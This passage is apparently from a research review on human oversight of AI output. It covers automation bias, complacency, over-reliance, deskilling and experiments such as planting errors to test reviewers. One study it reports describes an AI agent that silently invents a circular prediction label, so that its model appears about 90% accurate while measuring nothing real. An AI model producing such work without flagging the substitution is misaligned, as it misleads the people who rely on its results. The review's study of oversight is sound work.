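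The two studies may disagree because they measure AI adoption differently. A firm that recruits specialists to build AI into its operations has probably gone much further than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. But early 2023 was only a few months after ChatGPT's release, which is very soon for AI to have taken over much junior work. The firms recruiting specialists may have cut back on juniors for other reasons, or because they expected AI to do the work later. The Danish comparison could miss that last possibility, because a firm can stop hiring before it encourages anyone to use AI.

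## Experiments on complacency and over-reliance

If firms keep senior staff to check AI output but hire fewer people to produce drafts, the quality of the work depends on how well those staff check it. Psychologists were already using simulated cockpits in the early 1990s to study how well people monitor automated systems.

### Two kinds of mistake in a simulated cockpit

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

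After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. They were therefore able to spot the failures, but missed more of them when other tasks needed attention and the automation behaved predictably.

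The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* happens when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when an analyst doesn't notice that an AI-written brief leaves out a major lawsuit. A *commission error* happens when a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when the analyst keeps the AI's revenue figure even though the filing gives a different one.

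Skitka measured both in an experiment described in her NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

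Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events the aid missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
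| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the last row minus the first. The aid gained students about 11 correct responses and lost them about six, so those who had it did better overall. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of the 12 events did at least 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overestimating it can't explain these errors. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but the students' average guess for each figure was only about 82%. Warning them that the aid was unreliable would therefore probably have achieved little.

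### Attention, practice and expertise

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain complacency and automation bias largely in terms of attention, which competing tasks draw away. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it. Expertise can still help. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience detected more automation failures than non-pilots, although both groups became complacent.

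Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that working in pairs reduced neither. One likely reason training helped only with commission errors is that a trained person can question a wrong instruction but has nothing to question when an alert is missing. Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which is a little too pessimistic given the reduction in commission errors.

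Some people make commission errors because they never look at the other evidence. Others look at it but decide that the machine must be right, or look without taking it in. Requiring analysts to open the original filing before approving a brief addresses only the first problem.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites evidence that the bias occurs even when people have no competing tasks, and suggests that the difficulty of verifying the machine's output may contribute. Most office work is closer to this situation. An analyst may have a quiet hour to review a brief, but tracing every figure to its source is slow and dull.

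### A check that almost always finds nothing

A reliable AI gives its reviewer very little to find. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 drafts a week for 50 weeks, at 15 minutes each. The detection rates below are assumptions, chosen to represent a reviewer who becomes much less attentive as the AI improves:

| Over 1,000 drafts | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 99.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 50 | 5 |
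| Share the reviewer catches | 80% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 1.5 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 3.5 |
| Hours of checking per error caught | 6 | 167 |

The reviewer finds an error in most weeks with the less reliable AI, but only one or two a year with the better one, and each of those takes about a month of full-time checking to find. A reviewer is unlikely to stay alert under those conditions.

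But the better AI still leaves fewer errors in the finished work. This would be true even if the reviewer stopped checking altogether, unless the reviewer had caught more than 90% of the weaker AI's errors. An experiment can therefore show an alarming fall in detection even though clients receive better work.

### Recruiters and radiologists

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who used the better of two AIs performed worse than those who used the weaker one. According to Harvard's summary of the study, recruiters with the weaker AI were less likely to pick its recommended candidate automatically.

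Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular retelling in which recruiters with the better AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". The experiment supports the claim that they made less effort, but judging 44 applications is too short a task to show a loss of skill. Collins also asks, in the post's subtitle, whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. The question is fair because an employer who always followed the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time with no effort from recruiters. Making recruiters more attentive is worthwhile only if they then judge more accurately than the AI does alone.

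*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

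| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the advice was wrong. These drops in accuracy probably overstate the harm, because accuracy with correct advice includes any help the advice gave. The AI's error rate, 30%, was also very high. If inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would rate about 77% of mammograms correctly overall instead of 62%.

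A smaller study of brain scans found that enough experience could remove the effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI's marks but 23% with them. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

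Each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune to over-reliance. The marked vessels may also have been easier to check than a suggested rating, because an expert can look at the vessel and recognise a harmless variation, while a rating doesn't identify a specific feature to examine.

### Experiments with language models

Chatbots could make over-reliance worse because they write fluently whether or not they are right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, although the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

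*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares physicians' answers before and after they saw a language model's advice, across 736 responses. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct answer 64% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the bad advice 65% of the time and abandoned the correct answer in about a third of cases.

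Citations changed these figures a great deal:

| Physicians' response | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to accept advice, whether or not the advice was correct. This is a problem for the common recommendation that AI tools show their sources, because a source may persuade readers who never open it, even though it makes checking easier for those who do. The figures for advice with and without citations are only approximate, since even the overall rate of resisting wrong advice could plausibly be between 51% and 78%.

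Physicians can also make too little use of a good model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviews economic experiments, many of which paid participants for good decisions. Payment partly addresses the objection that people in laboratories don't check because nothing is at stake. In an experiment by Chevrier and colleagues, people were more likely to follow bad advice from an algorithm than from a person, and earned less as a result. Klingbeil and colleagues found that people could over-rely on AI advice even when it contradicted the information in front of them.

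Other experiments in the review found the opposite problem, under-reliance. Dargnies and colleagues found that managers often made hiring decisions themselves when an algorithm would have decided better, because they overestimated their own ability. Showing them their errors made them delegate more. Diecidue and colleagues found that people can respond too little to changes in the chance that a machine is right. That would help explain both over-reliance and under-reliance, since someone who trusts every system about equally will trust bad ones too much and good ones too little.

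### Telling complacency from efficiency

To show complacency, a study has to establish that people checked less than was worthwhile given what they knew. Missed errors are not enough evidence, because a person who misses an AI's error may still have used their time sensibly, like the workers in Huang and colleagues' model who do best for themselves by not checking.

The mammogram experiment shows that radiologists relied heavily on an AI whose early suggestions made it seem more reliable than it was. That is a real danger, but it doesn't show that the radiologists were careless. Suppose a radiologist working alone would rate 80% of scans correctly and, after ten correct suggestions, believes the AI is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated and exactly one of them is right, the radiologist should expect it to be the AI about 83% of the time, so following it is reasonable. But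 the AI was right on only 70% of the later scans. At that accuracy, it would be right in only 37% of these disagreements, and the radiologist should usually ignore it.

Researchers need to know how often the AI is wrong and how often participants think it is wrong. They also need to know how long a check takes, how many errors it catches and how much harm an error does. Collecting participants' answers without AI also lets researchers count how often people give up a correct judgement for wrong advice, a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* describes.

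Recording what people did is also important, because someone who never checked and someone who checked badly may submit the same wrong answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers, gave participants a search engine beside the chat, and logged what they did. The researchers then measured how much of the false information ended up in participants' finished work.

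By these standards, Skitka's experiment is fairly good evidence of complacency. The students thought the aid was wrong nearly one time in five, and they could check it by looking at a gauge on the same screen. They also steered no more accurately than students without the aid, so they didn't use the attention they saved to do better elsewhere. But they were taking part for course credit, so they may not have cared much about mistakes.

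In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people spent less time on statements for which the AI's confidence was high. This looks more like efficiency than complacency, because they lost little precision by doing so.

### Answering before seeing the AI's output

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. The simplest is to have them answer first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which such steps reduced over-reliance, but Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount that the steps that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating.

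People who answer before seeing the AI's answer may do no better than those who see it first. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Physicians diagnosed better with AI in either arrangement than with conventional resources, but they weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

The larger difficulty is the extra labour. In the earlier example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 5 minutes to instruct an AI and 15 to check its work. A person who does the whole task before looking at the AI's version spends at least 80 minutes, so delegation saves no time and the AI only provides a second opinion. This is practical for a radiologist who needs about a minute per scan, but not for an analyst who needs an hour per brief.

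A quicker version is for the analyst to write down the main figures or conclusion they expect before opening the draft. If this took five minutes, they would keep 20 of the 25 minutes that delegation saves on average. They would then have something to compare the draft with, although this wouldn't help with figures they had no expectation about.

### Prompts that make people reflect

Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts that ask people to think about an AI's plan before judging its work. They had 214 people review AI-written documents, such as a summary of product reviews, along with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step. One group was asked to identify assumptions behind the plan, another to consider what would happen if an important step changed, and a third to do both. A fourth group had no prompt.

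The paper's abstract recommends the assumptions prompt for reducing over-reliance. People given this prompt accepted the fewest faulty documents, but the only statistically significant difference was with the "what if" prompt, and it was small (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). Using either prompt or both did not significantly reduce over-reliance compared with using no prompt, which is the comparison an employer would care about.

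A further analysis makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions prompt cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no prompt. The adjusted results for the tasks are also the reverse of the raw ones, possibly because the analysis swapped accurate and inaccurate answers. If so, it would favour the prompt. Until this is settled, employers shouldn't rely on such prompts to catch errors.

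Prompts to the user may do more good before the AI starts writing. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two professional documents with AI. For the first document, some participants had on-screen controls that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. Those participants produced better writing, and their advantage lasted into the second document, which they wrote without the controls.

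But they found the first task more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful. A company that chose its tools by asking staff which they preferred might therefore reject the better one. The experiment measured the quality of the writing, not whether people caught the AI's errors. It therefore supports spending more effort on briefing, but it doesn't show that people can then do less checking.

### Planting errors on purpose

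Another remedy is to plant known errors among the items a person checks. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. This gives reviewers more to find. Parasuraman and colleagues saw better detection when reliability varied, which is indirect evidence that planting errors could help.

The reviewer whose AI is right 99.5% of the time has five errors to find in 1,000 drafts. If a manager plants 50 more, the reviewer has 55 to find. Suppose this raises the share caught from 30% back to 80%. The number of real errors missed then falls from 3.5 to 1. If each planted error takes ten minutes to prepare, the manager spends about eight hours to catch 2.5 more real errors, or a little over three hours for each.

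That is far less than the 167 hours of ordinary checking per error caught. But the reviewer still spends 250 hours reading drafts, so each real error caught now takes about 65 hours of work in total. Planting errors can therefore greatly improve a check that still isn't worth the time it takes.

Planting errors also lets the firm measure how good the check is. A reviewer who catches 40 of the 50 planted errors probably has a true detection rate of between about 70% and 90%. The firm could not get such an estimate from five real errors a year, some of which nobody ever finds. But the planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If the planted errors are typing mistakes and the real ones are invented sources, a reviewer could score well and still miss the invented sources. Before the work goes out, the firm also has to remove every planted error the reviewer missed.

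### Rules that require a person to check

Many laws and policies allow governments to use algorithms if a person oversees them. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because evidence suggests that they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe and shifting blame to the staff who are supposed to catch the errors.

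Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. He also wants the public to be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't propose dropping oversight and trusting the algorithm.

The experiments give him considerable support. Most of the mistakes above came from people who had access to better information, or who could have reached the right answer alone. Oversight can also fail because people ignore good advice. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Awuah and colleagues on screening teachers in Ghana, in which full automation did better than people assisted by AI because the evaluators disregarded the AI's recommendations. Requiring a person to make the final decision would have made those results worse.

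People's ability to oversee AI depends on the situation. In a study of loans by Wang and colleagues, which Irlenbusch reviews, people corrected some bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information. Irlenbusch concludes that oversight can correct errors only if people have relevant information that the system lacks, a reason to use it and the authority to overrule the system. A benefits officer who can telephone a claimant might meet these conditions, but one who sees only the algorithm's score and has two minutes per case doesn't.

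Oversight also gives people someone to appeal to, and appeals avoid much of the attention problem. Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. An officer who reviews them all encounters one error in every 200 cases. If 200 people appeal, including 30 who received wrong decisions, the officer handling appeals reviews a fiftieth as many cases and encounters an error in about one in seven, and each appeal shows where to look. However, the other 20 wrong decisions would stand, and appeals rarely correct mistakes that favour the claimant, because few people appeal against being overpaid.

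This reply narrows Green's argument more than it defeats it, because he asks for evidence that oversight works in each case. An agency could provide some of that evidence by planting errors in its own caseload and publishing the share its reviewers catch. If they caught only a third, the agency would have to change how they work or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

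## How experience of doing the work by hand affects trust and checking

A reviewer who knows the work should find more errors in it. An analyst who has built market briefs from company filings knows which figures tend to go wrong, while someone who has only read finished briefs may not. If people get that knowledge by doing the work by hand, delegating it to AI could slowly remove the experience they need to supervise it.

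"Experience" can mean at least four things here: practice at the task without AI, seniority (long service or a high position), practice with the AI tool, and having carried out every step of the task before AI took over parts of it. These often go together. A 50-year-old analyst who learned the trade before AI existed and has written hundreds of briefs by hand may have all four. But a manager can be very senior and not have written a brief for ten years, and a 23-year-old colleague may have more practice with the AI tool than the analyst.

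An employer needs to know which kind of experience makes people good at checking AI's work. Workers will get practice with the tool as they use it. New recruits can get practice without AI if the firm has them write some briefs by hand. But if good checking requires having learned the trade before AI existed, the number of good checkers can only fall as people retire.

### Twenty professionals and a hidden flaw

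In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same AI agent on the same task. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task a US software company had used to test job applicants.

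The data contained no record of which employees had left, as noted in the instructions. Without human intervention, the agent makes up a substitute. For example, it might label employees who work long hours as likely leavers, then use working hours to predict who has that label. Such a model appears about 90% accurate or better because the label is based on the same hours used to predict it, but this accuracy doesn't measure how well the model predicts who really leaves.

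Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of them submitted a circular one without noticing. Only two participants spotted the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were expert data scientists.

Ma and colleagues used a questionnaire to divide the participants into eight experts and 12 novices. They then tested how well the participants understood what they had made, for example by asking which information the model used. Experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. No novice recognised that their model was circular. But the experts finished less of the task. Two of the eight produced a complete working program with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices.

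Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, so the other five must have averaged about 82%. The experts who understood little had left nearly everything to the agent. One senior data scientist, who told the researchers "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

Across all participants, those who made more of the decisions themselves understood more (a correlation of 0.73) and finished less (−0.59). Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they would be, and none were more involved, although they had been describing their usual work rather than this unfamiliar task.

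People who trusted AI more were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. If a manager asked staff how sure they were of an AI-assisted analysis, their answers might therefore reflect their trust in AI more than the quality of the analysis.

Twenty people is a very small sample, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The gap between 51% and 22% comes from the eight experts and ten novices whose understanding could be scored. Their scores varied so much that, by a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 9 points in the novices' favour to 67 points in the experts'. The time limit probably also exaggerated how much experts lost by working carefully, since the original job applicants had several days.

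The study can't show which kind of experience helped, because its expertise score combines years of experience, confidence, and how often people do data science with and without AI. Seniority alone wasn't enough, since five of the 12 novices held senior positions. One of them, a designer, handed in complete work but scored zero on understanding it.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people in less detail. It draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

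Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language would count as a beginner.

A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Much of this gap reflects differences in what experts and novices work on. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation and several other factors, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output, or about 40% and 60% more over the whole scale.

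Experts also succeeded more often. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

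Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough to direct an agent fairly well. A background in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for people in other jobs.

However, Claude inferred expertise from the same transcripts it used to judge success. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, so a user who asked for tests would look more expert and also be more likely to leave evidence of success. Another was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Comparing similar tasks doesn't solve this problem; researchers would need to measure expertise before the session began.

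The rating measures how well someone knows the task, not how they learned it. Someone who learned the subject entirely from AI could get the same score as someone who had practised it by hand for years. Anthropic's earlier finding that people with more sessions use auto-approve more often is about experience with the tool, and a user with 750 sessions can still be a novice at the task they are delegating.

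### Senior staff who trust AI less

In the field study *Friend or Foe?*, Wang, Gao and Agarwal distinguished practice at a task from seniority. They built an AI for medical chart coders, who read patients' records and assign standard codes to what they find, and studied how much it helped coders at a publicly traded company.

Coders with more practice at the task gained more from the AI, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. The researchers attribute this to senior coders' lower trust in the AI rather than to seniority itself, and think the lower trust probably came from their broader responsibilities. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, advises employers to consider both task practice and seniority when they judge how well staff work with AI.

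It may be sensible for someone responsible for a whole team's results to rely on the AI less, even if their productivity then rises less, because they have more to lose from a wrong code. Their caution would count as under-reliance only if the AI was usually right when they rejected its advice, which a measure of productivity doesn't show.

Practice makes people faster by hand as well as better at supervision, so the finding that it raises the gain from AI is compatible with METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down most on the tasks they knew best. Practice raises the percentage of time saved only if it speeds up supervision proportionally more than work by hand. Suppose a beginner codes a chart in 20 minutes by hand and 14 with AI, while a practised coder needs 10 minutes by hand and 6 with AI. AI saves the beginner 30% and the practised coder 40%. But if the practised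 coder needed only 5 minutes by hand, using AI would take longer.

Among Ma and colleagues' 20 participants, those with higher expertise scores tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.51), so experienced people do not always trust AI less. The correlation may be partly because the score includes how often people use AI for data science, and people who distrust AI probably use it less.

### Trust that carries over to the next task

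People learn how reliable an AI tool is by using it, but what they learn may not apply to the next task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated AI assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammar errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

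Each task had ten rounds. In each round, people either accepted the AI's answer or gave their own. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If one person finishes the picture questions believing the AI is right 90% of the time and another believes 60%, their first estimates for the grammar task would differ by about 9 to 12 points on average, even though the AI is bad at grammar for both of them.

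Personality could explain part of this, because people who generally trust machines will give high estimates in every task. But when the researchers left people's earlier estimates out of the calculation, the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's first estimate on the next. Personality can't easily explain that result, because the order of the tasks was random.

Biswas and colleagues treat judging the AI afresh on each task as the rational standard. That is too strict for real AI, because better models tend to be better at many things, so good answers to one kind of question are some evidence of how well the AI will answer another. But a person can't tell how strong that evidence is without testing the AI on the new task.

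People also corrected their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would require. Someone whose estimate should have dropped from 80% to 60% would have lowered it only to about 70%. These people saw the correct answer every time, but an analyst who accepts a brief without checking it gets no evidence about whether it was right, so misplaced trust could last much longer in an office.

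Confidence in their own ability made people less likely to accept the AI's answer, even when they rated the AI equally highly. This confidence protects people only if it is justified. Someone who has done a task many times has good reason to feel confident about it, which may be one way that doing the work by hand helps.

### Losing the skill after using AI

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they no longer practised. Some of the most direct evidence on whether this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

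Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. That is a drop of about 60 patients per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 16 to 105.

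The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They had all trained long before this kind of AI existed, but that evidently didn't prevent the fall.

AI may not have caused all of it. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so something else could have changed during those months. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the season, longer-term trends and differences between the patients as possible causes. In remarks published in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

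Differences in patients' age and sex are unlikely to explain the lower detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for both, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma in the later patients.

There was no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations in both periods, and cancer in six patients before and eight after, but these numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

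It also seems unlikely that someone with nearly 28 years of experience would forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. The doctors may have become less attentive because they got used to the AI pointing things out. If so, their ability could return quickly once they stopped using the AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors stop. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often they found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across:

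| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, but neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

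That would reconcile the two studies, but the Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss. For the more experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, and what they learned could have hidden a loss.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. In that study, doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after their clinic introduced it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study lasted three years, so the doctors may have improved for other reasons.

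Most offices are more like the Polish centres than the Norwegian trial, because AI stays available and people only sometimes work without it. Patients may still benefit from AI overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. A decline in doctors' own ability to find growths matters mainly when the AI is off or misses one.

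### Learning something new with AI

People who use AI from the start of their careers may never acquire the skill that the Polish doctors seemed to be losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial on this at Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to all of them. Half had an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

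The programmers with AI learned less on average than those without it. They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic. The gap may be slightly smaller, since Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

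The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. People without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them to recognise such errors.

Results varied greatly with how people used the AI:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
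| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. Asking questions may have protected their learning, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may simply have been keener or better programmers. Each group also had only two to seven people.

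The trial assigned AI access at random, so it is good evidence that access reduced what people learned in that session, but weaker evidence about effects over a career. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, and nobody tested what they remembered a month later. They received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study an unfamiliar library. In ordinary work, someone checking AI-written code can also look things up.

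The trial used GPT-4o in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm to learning, because a person using an agent doesn't have to work out what to ask. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. This is weaker evidence than the programming trial provides, because people who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help.

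The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger, randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam they took unaided. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought the tutor was working very well.

### Whether learning before AI makes a difference

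None of these studies isolates the effect of having learned the trade before AI existed:

| Study | Kind of experience that varied | When people learned the work |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Years, confidence, and practice with and without AI, in one score | Not compared |
| Anthropic, coding sessions | Knowledge of the task | Unknown |
| *Friend or Foe?* | Practice at the task, and seniority | Not compared |
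| Biswas and colleagues | A few minutes' practice with the AI | Not compared |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Recent use of AI | All before AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Number of earlier colonoscopies, and recent use of AI | Not compared |
| Shen and Tamkin | Years of coding, and use of AI while learning | More than half before AI coding tools |

Comparing workers with more and fewer years of experience can't show whether learning to do the work by hand makes people better at checking it. In 2026, everyone with ten years' experience started in 2016, before ChatGPT's release, and nobody who started after it has much more than four years' experience. If the more experienced workers are better at checking, the reason could be either their extra years or the way they learned.

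Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning trainees to learn a job with or without AI and giving both groups the same hours of practice. A year later, they could have everyone check the same AI output and count the planted errors each group found.

The studies suggest that learning to work by hand first gives people limited protection against learning less when they later use AI. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had at least seven years of coding experience, so they began before AI coding assistants were widely available. At every level of experience, people who used AI while learning a new tool scored lower on average than people who didn't.

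*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closest to comparing the generations. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, so some started before AI tools spread and others after. Codeforces doesn't prevent AI use, and the researchers treat a pattern in users' practice records as a sign of it.

Users who showed more of this pattern generally improved more slowly, but those who had reached elite programming contests did not. Elite competitors who started in the AI era and shifted more towards the pattern tended to perform better when AI wasn't allowed. The researchers suggest that qualifying for these contests selects for people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it.

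So at least some people who learn in the AI era become very good without it. They are exceptional competitors, though, and the study measures how well they write programs, not how well they check an AI's work.

### Teaching people to check

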